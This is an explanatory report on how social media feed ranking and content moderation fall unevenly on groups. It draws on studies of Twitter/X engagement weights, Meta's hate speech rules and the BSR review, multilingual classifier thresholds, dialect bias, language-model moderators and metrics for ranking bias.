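The direct evidence on hostile posts comes mainly from a February 2023 audit of Twitter, reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten newest from accounts the user followed (the chronological feed). The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings varied within the chronological feed.

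| Rating | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

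Readers liked the tweets the algorithm chose very slightly more overall, but liked the political tweets it chose less. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithmic feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies test whether users come back to their feeds. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

The researchers then sorted the same tweets by a different objective. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and made a new feed from the ten highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. The tweets and ratings stayed the same, so the difference must come from the sorting rule. This is the most direct evidence here that the objective produces the tilt.

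The new feed was tilted too, towards the reader's own side. It was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side, though it too drew on a pool of only about twenty tweets per person.

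The comparison with the chronological feed doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because Twitter's algorithmic feed included tweets from strangers and the chronological one didn't. Part of the extra anger may have come from the choice of candidate tweets rather than from the scoring. The participants were also younger than Twitter's American users and more often Democrats (56%, against 43% in a national survey), and the study captured their feeds only at single moments.

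### Posts that clash with users' values

In a later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues avoided the problem of strangers' posts by looking only at posts from accounts that people already followed. They examined which of these posts the For You feed promoted. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and collected both feeds through a browser extension.

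The participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated how much each value raised or lowered a post's chance of promotion, and correlated the result with each person's ranking of the values. A correlation of 1 would mean the algorithm favoured values in exactly the user's order, and −1 would mean the reverse order.

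People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. The average correlation between people's values and those in the posts the algorithm promoted from these accounts was −0.15. The algorithm promoted posts about conformity to rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and concern for others.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
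|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a second study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Posts the user liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain both the clash and the gap between the parties. People like and repost what they agree with, but Democrats in particular also reply to posts they object to. X's ranking weighted replies heavily, so it may have counted these objections as interest and shown people more such posts, which drew more objections.

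The data on this last step are limited. The researchers recorded 961 reactions from 149 people, and only 6.8% of these, or about 65, were replies. They say the mechanism needs a causal test. Their results also suggest another explanation. The posts that get the most engagement on X as a whole mostly express values closer to those of Republicans, so an algorithm that only promoted popular posts would suit Republicans better, whatever Democrats replied to. Any deliberate boost, for instance to paying accounts, would show up in the same estimates, so the study can't establish that the whole gap is implicit bias.

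*Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Stanford HAI's own summary of the paper, reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, which goes further than the paper does. Likes and reposts were far more common than replies, and people gave them to posts that matched their values.

Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, supported the reply mechanism in his response to the study, saying that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor", according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier, who gave no data, added that in July 2026 X had given predicted replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

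A bonus for replies would reduce ragebait by ranking friends' conversations above strangers' provocations. The bonus appears to be 15 points on top of the usual 5, based on Mick's figure of 20. With a like worth 0.5 points, post B from a stranger scores 0.06, while a friend's post with the same chances of engagement scores 0.21. As a side effect, people with few mutual followers probably get little from the bonus.

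Li and Gao treat replying as thoughtful because it requires reading and writing, while Epstein and colleagues treat many replies as confrontations. Both can be right about their own data. A reply that patiently corrects a post adds as much to its score as one that insults its author, so the same weight on replies can help both mainstream news and posts that make people furious.

### Popularity and new posts

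In a running feed, a post's chance of a reaction depends on how the system ranked it before, whereas the examples so far treat that chance as fixed. Attention on X is extremely unequal. In Li and Gao's collection, the median post had 17 impressions and no replies, reposts or quotes. Among about 19,000 original posts with links to rated news sites, the top tenth received 98% of the impressions. This is partly because some authors have far more followers than others, but a ranking can also magnify small differences.

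D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, model how rewarding engagement tilts a feed. In their model, readers arrive one at a time at a list of news items sorted by popularity. Each reader clicks on one item, preferring those near the top and those that match their politics, and may then "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing. The item gains popularity, and the next reader sees the updated list.

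Position alone has a large effect on clicks. If each place in a list of ten gets 1.2 times as many clicks as the place below it, the first item gets about five times as many as an equally appealing item in last place. The model starts with a random order, so an item can get ahead by luck.

The reward for highlighting determines whose clicks count most. In the model, a plain click adds 1 to an item's popularity and a highlighted click adds 1 + η, where the platform chooses η. Suppose ten moderate readers click on a moderate article and highlight it 10% of the time, while four extreme readers click on an extreme article and highlight it 30% of the time.

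| | Clicks | Expected highlights | Popularity if η = 0 | Popularity if η = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate article | 10 | 1 | 10 | 110 |
| Extreme article | 4 | 1.2 | 4 | 124 |

With the reward, the extreme article ranks first even though fewer than half as many people chose it. Moderate readers who arrive later see it at the top, and some click on it because of its position.

A second setting, λ, controls personalisation. At 0, everyone sees the same list. At 1, readers on the left, in the centre and on the right have separate lists, and one group's clicks don't affect the other groups' lists. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured readers' habits in one experiment, used them to run 1,000 simulations of each setting, and then tested the model on hundreds of people in a live version. A strong reward combined with strong personalisation led people to read more extreme and more polarised news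 than a list with neither.

The live experiment changed both settings at once, as Facebook arguably did in 2018, so only the simulations can separate their effects. A reward of 100 clicks per highlight is also very high. The study measured what people read, which may not change what they believe.

A popularity ranking puts new posts at a disadvantage because they start with no reactions. Collaborative filtering has the same cold-start problem with new items. Platforms often add explicit bonuses by hand to counter this implicit tilt against new posts. Antipov reported that X's August 2026 code contained bonuses for new authors. X also gives new posts from smaller accounts a trial in strangers' feeds, at around sixteenth place according to Mick. Milli and colleagues cite a finding that Twitter users viewed about 30 tweets in a session, which means many would scroll that far.

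### Authors learn what travels

Authors can see which of their posts do well, and some adjust. If replies help a post reach more people, authors can gain reach by ending with a provocative question, and those who would never do that lose reach to those who will. X's labels for posts that fish for replies make sense only if enough authors write such posts.

This loop is difficult to study because authors write the same posts for all their readers. If a company tries a new weight on 1% of users, authors have almost no reason to change what they write, so the test can't show what they would do if the weight applied to everyone. Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one doesn't solve the problem. Once authors have learned to write angrier posts, the newest posts from followed accounts are angrier too, and a study like that of Milli and colleagues will understate what the algorithm has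 done over the years. Milli and colleagues raise this possibility, along with the opposite one that the short-term effects on readers fade.

### What happens when the objective changes

If the objective causes the tilt, a different objective should reduce it, and perhaps its effects on people too. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this so far. From September 2024 to February 2025, around the American presidential election, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. It intercepted the top 30 to 50 items each platform served and applied one of five alternative rankings, or left the feed alone for the 2,729 people in the control group.

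The main outcome was affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The effects below are again in standard deviations.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts up | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults and moral outrage down | −0.042 |
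| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that cut across party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties should find valuable | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources of varied politics | −0.044 |

Pooled across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year, so the drop is equal to about two and a half years of that rise.

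Only three of the ten outcomes the researchers chose in advance changed. They found no significant effect on support for political violence, how much support for it people thought there was, empathy with the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news, even among those whose feeds contained extra news. The result for polarisation passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, which is weak evidence when testing ten outcomes. It is more believable because all five rankings had effects in the same direction and an earlier ten-day experiment on X had found a drop of 2.1 points.

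Users' experience of the platforms was the second outcome to change, and it became slightly worse (−0.038). Add News and Challenging Stereotypes were largely responsible. Both added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow, which may have displaced posts they valued.

The third measure was time spent, which fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. A company trying to maximize time spent should have been hard to beat on this measure, but outsiders did slightly better than X without access to its systems.

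The experiment is an incomplete test of the objective. The extension could only rearrange or replace posts after the platform had chosen them for its own purposes. It didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and people writing posts had no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform made such a change for everyone, which is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test this. Earlier experiments that gave people a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarisation, nor did a recent one on X in *Nature*. There is good evidence that the sorting rule changes how hostile a feed is, but much weaker evidence that this changes how people feel about each other.

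### Whether engagement shows what people want

Defenders of engagement ranking can say that it gives people what they choose. Economists often trust what people do (revealed preferences) over what they say (stated preferences), because survey answers may not predict behaviour and people may say whatever sounds respectable. The algorithm does well by this standard, since in Twitter's own experiments people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. Even in the ratings that Milli and colleagues collected, users slightly preferred the tweets it selected overall.

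Researchers have mistakenly blamed the algorithm for what people seek out. Many suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to extremist channels, but later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites.

The defence is strongest for likes and reposts, which match people's values in Epstein and colleagues' data. It is weaker for the weights, which someone at Twitter chose. A user who replies to a post shows that they wanted to reply, but not that a reply is worth 27 likes. The company could answer that it tests weights by whether users stay, so users set them indirectly. But such a test measures the average user, and a weight that suits most people can serve a minority badly. The extra minutes on X in Stray and colleagues' experiment also suggest that the existing weights weren't the best ones even for keeping people there.

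People can also choose something and regret it. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to take up the recommendations based on what they actually wanted and enjoyed them more, but afterwards they felt their time had been less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If that holds for social media, a company that maximises clicks may be working against its own long-term interest.

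Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms ask users about individual posts, predict the answers and use the predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can bring users back more often. Engagement still dominates ranking, partly because every user produces reactions all day and few answer surveys.

Asking people what they want has its own risks. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built on stated values could become echo chambers, which fits the finding that ranking by users' stated preferences removed the other side's tweets. An objective based on surveys would also depend most on the people who answer them, whose tastes may differ from everyone else's.

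## How moderation rules and thresholds fall unevenly on different groups

Moderation systems sometimes remove or demote posts that broke no rule, which harms the people who wrote them, and sometimes leave up posts that did break one, which harms the people those posts attack. Either mistake can fall mostly on one group even when a platform applies the same rules to everyone.

### How a rule is worded

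In 2017, ProPublica published internal Facebook rules on hate speech. The rules protected categories such as race, sex and religion, but they protected a group defined by two attributes only if both attributes were protected. The Daily Beast's *Facebook Censor Rules Don’t Protect ‘Subset’ Groups From Hate Speech* recounted that the rules covered "white men" but not "black children" or "female drivers", because neither childhood nor driving was a protected category. Someone could write such a rule without considering how it would affect black children.

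The rules were also race-blind, meaning they treated an insult to white people the same as an insult to black people. Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg described the results in The Washington Post in November 2021, using internal documents. According to one from April 2020, about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal consisted of contempt, disgust or claims of inferiority directed at white people and men. Yet 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful in 2019 targeted black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people.

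Facebook's researchers attributed the mismatch to the race-blind rules and to software that concentrated on common, milder insults such as "men are pigs" and missed rarer, worse ones. They also cited Facebook's decision not to let the software delete many slurs automatically, because it couldn't tell an attack from friendly use within a group.

The 90% figure isn't an error rate. Software that caught all insults equally well would produce the same figure if users wrote nine insults about white people and men for every one about anyone else. User reports are an imperfect comparison because they measure what people find harmful, not what breaks the rules. The documents show that most of what Facebook's software removed was not what users considered worst, which could happen even if the software applied the rules correctly.

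It was hard for Facebook to decide whether software should delete slurs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2021 test in which four hate-speech classifiers judged harmless uses of reclaimed slurs correctly only about 18% to 40% of the time. If Facebook had let software of that quality delete slurs, it would have removed many posts by black and gay users talking among themselves. Because it didn't, the same users saw more slurs meant as attacks.

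The researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. They proposed that the software automatically delete only hate against the five groups that users considered worst affected: people who are black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ or of multiple races. The software would still delete direct threats against anyone. Executives rejected most of the proposal in February 2020. A Facebook spokesman said the plan would have reduced automatic removals, for example of claims that women are inferior. Dwoskin and colleagues also found a warning in a document about objections from "conservative partners".

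The executives did agree to stop automatically deleting insults to white people, men and Americans, which reduced deletions by about 10,000 a day, according to Fox Business' *Facebook ditches racially neutral approach to policing hate speech*. Both the plan and the smaller change would replace an implicit bias with an explicit one. Whether that is fairer depends on whether fairness means the same rule for every target or the same protection from harm.

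A rule can also reproduce an imbalance from outside the company. During the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian speech. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called for an independent inquiry. Meta commissioned one from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its findings in September 2022.

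Meta forbids praise for organisations it lists as dangerous. The list partly follows American terrorism designations, which focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. It included Hamas, which governed Gaza, and the rule had no exception for praising a listed group's work as a government. A resident of Gaza who thanked the authorities for repairing a road could therefore break the rule, while an Israeli who thanked the city council could not. The penalties for breaking this rule were also particularly severe.

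BSR called bias intentional if a company deliberately treats some people differently, and unintentional if policies that look neutral, or that exist to comply with the law, affect some people differently. It found no intentional bias at Meta but "various instances of unintentional bias" against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. Human rights organisations disagreed in a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), blaming Meta's "constant and deliberate actions" to censor Palestinians. BSR relied on interviews and on data that Meta supplied, so it could have missed intent that staff concealed, but the causes it identified would have produced unequal results even without intent.

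### Which languages get a classifier

In May 2021, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. Its systems flagged Arabic posts at a much higher rate than Hebrew posts, and BSR found that Meta also wrongly removed more Arabic content per user. Hebrew posts that broke the rules were more likely to stay up, partly because Meta had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and moderators in the preceding weeks. The lack of a Hebrew classifier spared people who wrote in Hebrew some wrongful removals, but it also gave the targets of hostile Hebrew posts less protection.

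BSR couldn't establish the size of the bias because nobody knew what share of posts in either language broke the rules. Some of the difference in flagging may therefore reflect a difference in behaviour. Meta also wrongly removed some Israeli posts and missed some incitement against Israelis.

Data bias can't explain the missing Hebrew classifier, because no model existed, but it may have affected the Arabic one. BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, partly because it was trained on the decisions of reviewers who didn't always understand the dialect.

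A classifier may also work badly in a language it officially covers. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the online-safety company Tuteliq, tested whether five open systems could tell hateful sentences from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two current guard models, which are language models built to screen text. The systems did worse than a native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew as the systems improved.

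Moderation by users can also affect groups unevenly. In X's Community Notes programme, users write corrections to misleading posts, and X shows a correction only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that a small language community may have too few raters for corrections to be shown, even if those raters hold the full range of opinions.

### One threshold for two languages

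Suppose a platform has classifiers for two languages and removes every post that scores above the same threshold. Users write 10,000 posts in each language, and 2% of them break a rule. We can describe the classifier's performance with three measures:

- **Recall** is the share of rule-breaking posts that it catches.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of innocent posts that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged posts that really broke the rule.

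Recall is 80% in both languages, but the false positive rate is 1% in the first and 3% in the second.

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 200 | 200 |
| Of those, removed | 160 | 160 |
| Innocent posts | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Of those, wrongly removed | 98 | 294 |
| Precision | 160 of 258 (62%) | 160 of 454 (35%) |

A post that follows the rule is three times as likely to be removed if it is in the second language, although speakers of that language break the rule no more often. Recall is the same for both languages, so a company that checked only recall would miss this difference.

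The company could raise the threshold for the second language until the false positive rate falls to 1%. But recall would also fall, say to 55%, leaving up 90 rule-breaking posts instead of 40. Until it has a better classifier, the company can provide equal protection from wrongful removal or equal protection from abuse, but not both. The classifier may be weaker in the second language because of its training data, but people set the threshold and so decide which of the two groups bears the harm.

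In practice, hate speech makes up much less than 2% of posts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, the classifier in the example would catch about 23 of 29 hateful posts in each language but would wrongly remove about 100 posts in the first and 300 in the second. Its precision would drop to 19% and 7%, respectively.

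Tonneau and colleagues also ran existing classifiers on the tweets and found that no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, achieved high recall only with very low precision. Results were especially poor in non-European languages. They were also worse in English than in several other European languages, so a shortage of training data can't fully explain the poor results.

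A classifier that is good at telling hateful content from harmless content can still miss most of the hateful content if its threshold is badly chosen. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024, partly on a dataset of hateful and harmless sentences in which the hateful ones mostly avoid slurs. Given one sentence of each kind, Google's Perspective API would score the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. Yet at the threshold used in the test, it missed 75% of the hateful sentences and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give their customers better guidance on setting thresholds.

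### Who reviews a post and who appeals

Classifiers that are too inaccurate to remove posts on their own can still help human reviewers choose which posts to check. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Tonneau and colleagues simulated reviewers who started with high-scoring tweets that were already attracting attention, using the reported number of moderators for each of six languages. On average, the reviewers prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets. They reduced it noticeably in English, French and German but almost not at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. About 1,000 moderators were enough for a large reduction in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many.

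Twitter's removals didn't follow this pattern. Five months after the tweets appeared, 20.4% of the hateful ones were gone, and this share did not detectably differ by language. The most likely reason is that Twitter rarely removed tweets for being hateful, so unequal staffing made little difference. A hateful tweet was at most about three percentage points more likely to disappear than a comparable neutral one, whereas for scams the difference was 29 points. Because hateful tweets are so rare, the study could also have missed modest differences between languages.

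Which reviewer receives a post also matters. BSR suspected that Meta sent Palestinian posts to Arabic speakers who didn't know the dialect. Hebrew reviewers were less likely to have this problem, because Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel. In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) reported that since November 2024 it had been directing Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. The company expects fewer errors but gave no figures. Citing limited resources, it also decided not to track how much hate speech targets each protected group, which makes it harder to tell whether Muslims, Jews and gay people receive equal protection.

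Reviewers and contractors can also add to the rules by accident. In May 2021, an outsourced worker for Meta added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a blocklist while copying terms from an American sanctions list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade. Al-Aqsa is also the name of one of the holiest mosques in Islam, and many people were using the hashtag to post about events there. The software applied the blocklist to everyone's searches, so one person's mistake had a systematic effect.

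When Meta wrongly removes a post, the author may also receive a strike, and strikes can reduce the reach of later posts. Meta cancels a false strike only if the author appeals successfully, so equal error rates can still lead to unequal punishment if one group appeals less often. Suppose Meta gives a false strike to 100 people in each of two equally large groups, and every appeal succeeds. If 60 people appeal in the first group and 20 in the second, 40 people in the first and 80 in the second keep their strikes. BSR didn't measure whether Palestinians appealed less often than Israelis.

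People are unlikely to contest a penalty they don't know about. At the time of BSR's review, Meta told users when it made their accounts harder to find in search, but not when it placed their posts lower in feeds. BSR recommended that Meta explain how a post had broken a rule, so that users could write informed appeals. Meta replied that it already did this in the vast majority of cases, and in 2025 it stopped prioritising work on the rest.

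### Bias learned from labels

Dialect bias usually starts in the training data. As Sabadin and colleagues recount, Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that features of African American English were correlated with the label "toxic" in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on these datasets learned the pattern, and tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as other tweets to be labelled offensive. The same year, another team trained classifiers on five datasets and found racial bias in all of them.

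With a higher threshold, a platform would wrongly remove fewer such tweets, but the model would still score them too high compared with others. Improving the labels is a more direct remedy. In Sap's study, annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Designers also choose what annotators see before they label a post, so some data bias begins with their decisions.

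Dialect bias persists in language models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested how models rate pairs of tweets that express the same intent in African American English and in standard English. The models rated the two dialects differently, and the difference was larger when they saw both versions together.

### The charge of anti-conservative moderation

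American conservatives have long accused platforms of censoring them. When Mark Zuckerberg announced in 2025 that Meta would move its moderation teams from California to Texas, he cited "the concern that biased employees are overly censoring content" (Sinha, 2025, *Why False Bias Claims Don’t Undermine the Case for Social Media Regulation*).

Platforms have punished conservatives more often than liberals. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted hashtags about the American election in October 2020, half for Donald Trump and half for Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

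The Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Because conservatives often distrust professional fact-checkers, the researchers also had politically balanced groups of laypeople rate the sites, and the results were similar.

A neutral rule can produce a higher suspension rate in one group than in another. Suppose a platform suspends 40% of the accounts that regularly share false news, whatever their politics, and no others. If 10% of accounts on one political side regularly share false news and 40% on the other side do, the platform suspends 4% of the first side and 16% of the second.

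Mosleh and his colleagues showed that differences in behaviour could explain the suspensions, but they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't rule out bias. A stronger test would compare users who behaved alike. *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?* (Macpherson, 2025), a review for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, describes a 2020 study of YouTube that came closer to this. Comments under right-leaning videos were more likely to be removed, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for factors such as extreme content, misinformation and dislikes.

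Critics can still object that the people who define misinformation may be biased. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, addressed this by examining English-language Community Notes, which rely on ordinary users, from January 2023 to June 2024. Republicans had written 60% of the posts for which users proposed notes, and 70% of the posts whose notes gained support from users with differing views. The 70% share is 2.3 times the Democrats' share, although Democrats posted more on X overall.

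The gap widened under the requirement for agreement between opponents, which should have narrowed it if hostile note-writers had been the cause. The exact ratio is less certain, because two other ways of inferring users' politics gave 1.7 and 2.1. Notes also cover only posts that somebody chose to challenge, so they don't measure all the misinformation on X.

Even if everyone agreed on what was false, a platform would have to decide how severely to punish falsehood compared with other offences. In *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025) studied how more than 13 million Twitter users shared posts by members of Congress between 2009 and 2019. A standard classifier rated the posts liberals shared as more toxic than those conservatives shared. A platform that was strict about insults and lenient about falsehoods might therefore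 punish liberals more, though a toxic post need not break any rule and people share much besides politicians' posts.

The unequal suspensions are systematic, but they alone don't show that Twitter treated anyone unfairly. A critic would also need evidence that Twitter punished conservatives more severely for the same behaviour, or an argument that its rules were unreasonable. Similarly, Palestinians were more likely than Israelis to break Meta's rule on dangerous organisations, but this alone would be no better evidence of bias than the suspensions of Trump supporters. BSR has a stronger case because it also found more wrongful removals in Arabic and a specific flaw in the rule, which had no exception for praising a government's work.

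A group can have more posts removed without having more removed wrongly. In a survey that Macpherson discusses, conservatives, transgender people and black people all reported more removals than other users. The conservatives' posts had often broken the rules, for example with hate speech or false claims about COVID-19. Transgender and black users often lost posts about their own identities that followed the rules or fell into a grey area.

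### Language models as moderators

Large language models let a platform write its moderation rules in ordinary language and change them without collecting new labels, but models differ in how they apply the same idea of hate speech. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on sentences about 125 groups. The systems agreed most about attacks based on race, gender and sexual orientation, but PsyPost reported that their scores varied widely for a hateful sentence about "woke people" and for another about Christians. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation model from Mistral flagged slurs even in sentences that praised the group, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. Switching models can therefore change which groups a platform protects, even if its rules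 stay the same.

High average accuracy can conceal such differences. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four recent models from Chinese companies on 421 sentence templates, changing only which of seven groups each sentence was about. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, which is the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences. To measure uneven protection, the researchers calculated

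excess misses for a group = its miss rate − the average miss rate for the other six groups on the same templates

For women, the excess was 8.3 percentage points with the model Hy4 Preview and 4.4 points with DeepSeek Flash. The models' explanations suggest a reason. Hy4 classified a sentence expressing disdain for "these women" as personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about "these trans people" as hate speech. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reaches its decision, but they are what a human reviewer would read.

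Wang and Song then gave the models a written definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess for women fell only to 6.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance. The definition didn't mention immigrants, and the excess for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4's output gave their absence from the list as the reason. As with Facebook's rule about black children, the wording left a group without protection. The test used artificial English sentences, so the gaps may differ in real posts.

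The same experiment also shows how a test can exaggerate bias. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But the full test included reclaimed slurs for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that were identical except for the group, the excess for black people shrank to 3.6 points. The model's main problem was with reclaimed slurs, so a platform that changed how the model treats every mention of black people would be targeting the wrong cause.

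Telling a model to take a political point of view can also change what it flags. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) told models to adopt left-wing or right-wing personas. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, became more sensitive to hate against their assigned side. In *SubData* (2024), left-wing personas flagged more hate speech in general, rather than more hate speech against particular groups. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) found almost no effect on posts that combined text and images. Because the effect varies so much with the model and the material, a company can't assume a prompt is neutral because it was neutral in someone else's test. Vague labels, such as the "slop" score that X leaves undefined in its code, give a model even more room to apply its own standard.

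## How to put a number on the bias of a ranking

Every measure of ranking bias compares the ranking with something else, such as the posts that were available, the feed people would have seen under another algorithm, or the attention each group ought to get. Auditors need this comparison because no rule defines how high a post should rank. In moderation, a written rule defines which posts should have stayed up, so auditors can count errors post by post.

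### Separating the ranking from the posts it started with

If 70% of the political posts in a feed come from one party, the ranking isn't necessarily biased, because that party may have written 70% of the posts. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, separated the two causes for Twitter's search engine. They scored tweets from −1 (Republican) to +1 (Democratic) and defined three quantities:

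input bias = the average score of all posts that match the search

output bias = the average of the running averages down the list of results

ranking bias = output bias − input bias

Input bias is the average bias people would see if the search engine picked matching posts at random. It concerns the posts available for ranking, unlike data bias, which concerns the examples a model learned from.

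Suppose a search matches a large pool of posts, half scored +1 and half −1, so the input bias is 0. The top four results score +1, +1, −1 and +1.

| Position | Score | Average so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1 | 0.5 |

The output bias is (1 + 1 + 0.33 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.71, and the ranking added all of it. A plain average of the four scores would be only 0.5. Running averages give more weight to the top of the list because the first post counts in all four of them and the fourth post in only one. The first post has more than eight times the weight of the fourth.

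But one short list is weak evidence. If someone shuffled this pool and took the first four posts, there would be a three in eight chance of an output bias of at least 0.71 in one direction or the other. Kulshrestha and colleagues therefore recorded the top 20 results for 25 searches about the American presidential primaries every ten minutes for a week in December 2015, and averaged the results. The 28,800 lists are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they contained only about 35,000 different tweets, so successive lists must have been very similar.

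Searches for Bernie Sanders had the same output bias as the example, 0.71, but most of it came from the input, which had a bias of 0.55. The ranking added only 0.16. For Jeb Bush, the input leaned slightly Democratic (0.09) and the results leaned Republican (−0.31), a ranking bias of −0.40. When the researchers sorted the same tweets purely by number of retweets, the ranking bias for Bush was −0.46, so popularity alone could account for this tilt.

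Averaging stance over topics can hide an ideological bias. Gezici, Lipani and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results*, examined Google's and Bing's news results for 57 controversial questions. They found no bias towards "for" or "against" but did find an ideological bias. Both can be true because, in the United States, support for legal abortion is usually liberal, while support for the Cuba embargo is usually conservative. If the results lean 0.3 towards "for" on abortion and 0.3 towards "against" on the embargo, the average stance is 0, but both sets of results lean liberal.

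### Amplification

Amplification compares the reach of the same posts under two rankings:

amplification = reach in the algorithmic feed / reach in the baseline feed − 1

A value of 0% means equal reach, and 100% means double. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this measure on an experiment inside the company. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed, and the researchers compared them with a random 4% who had the ranked one. Their exact formula allows for the different sizes of the groups:

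amplification = (people reached in the ranked group + 1) / (4 × people reached in the chronological group + 4) − 1

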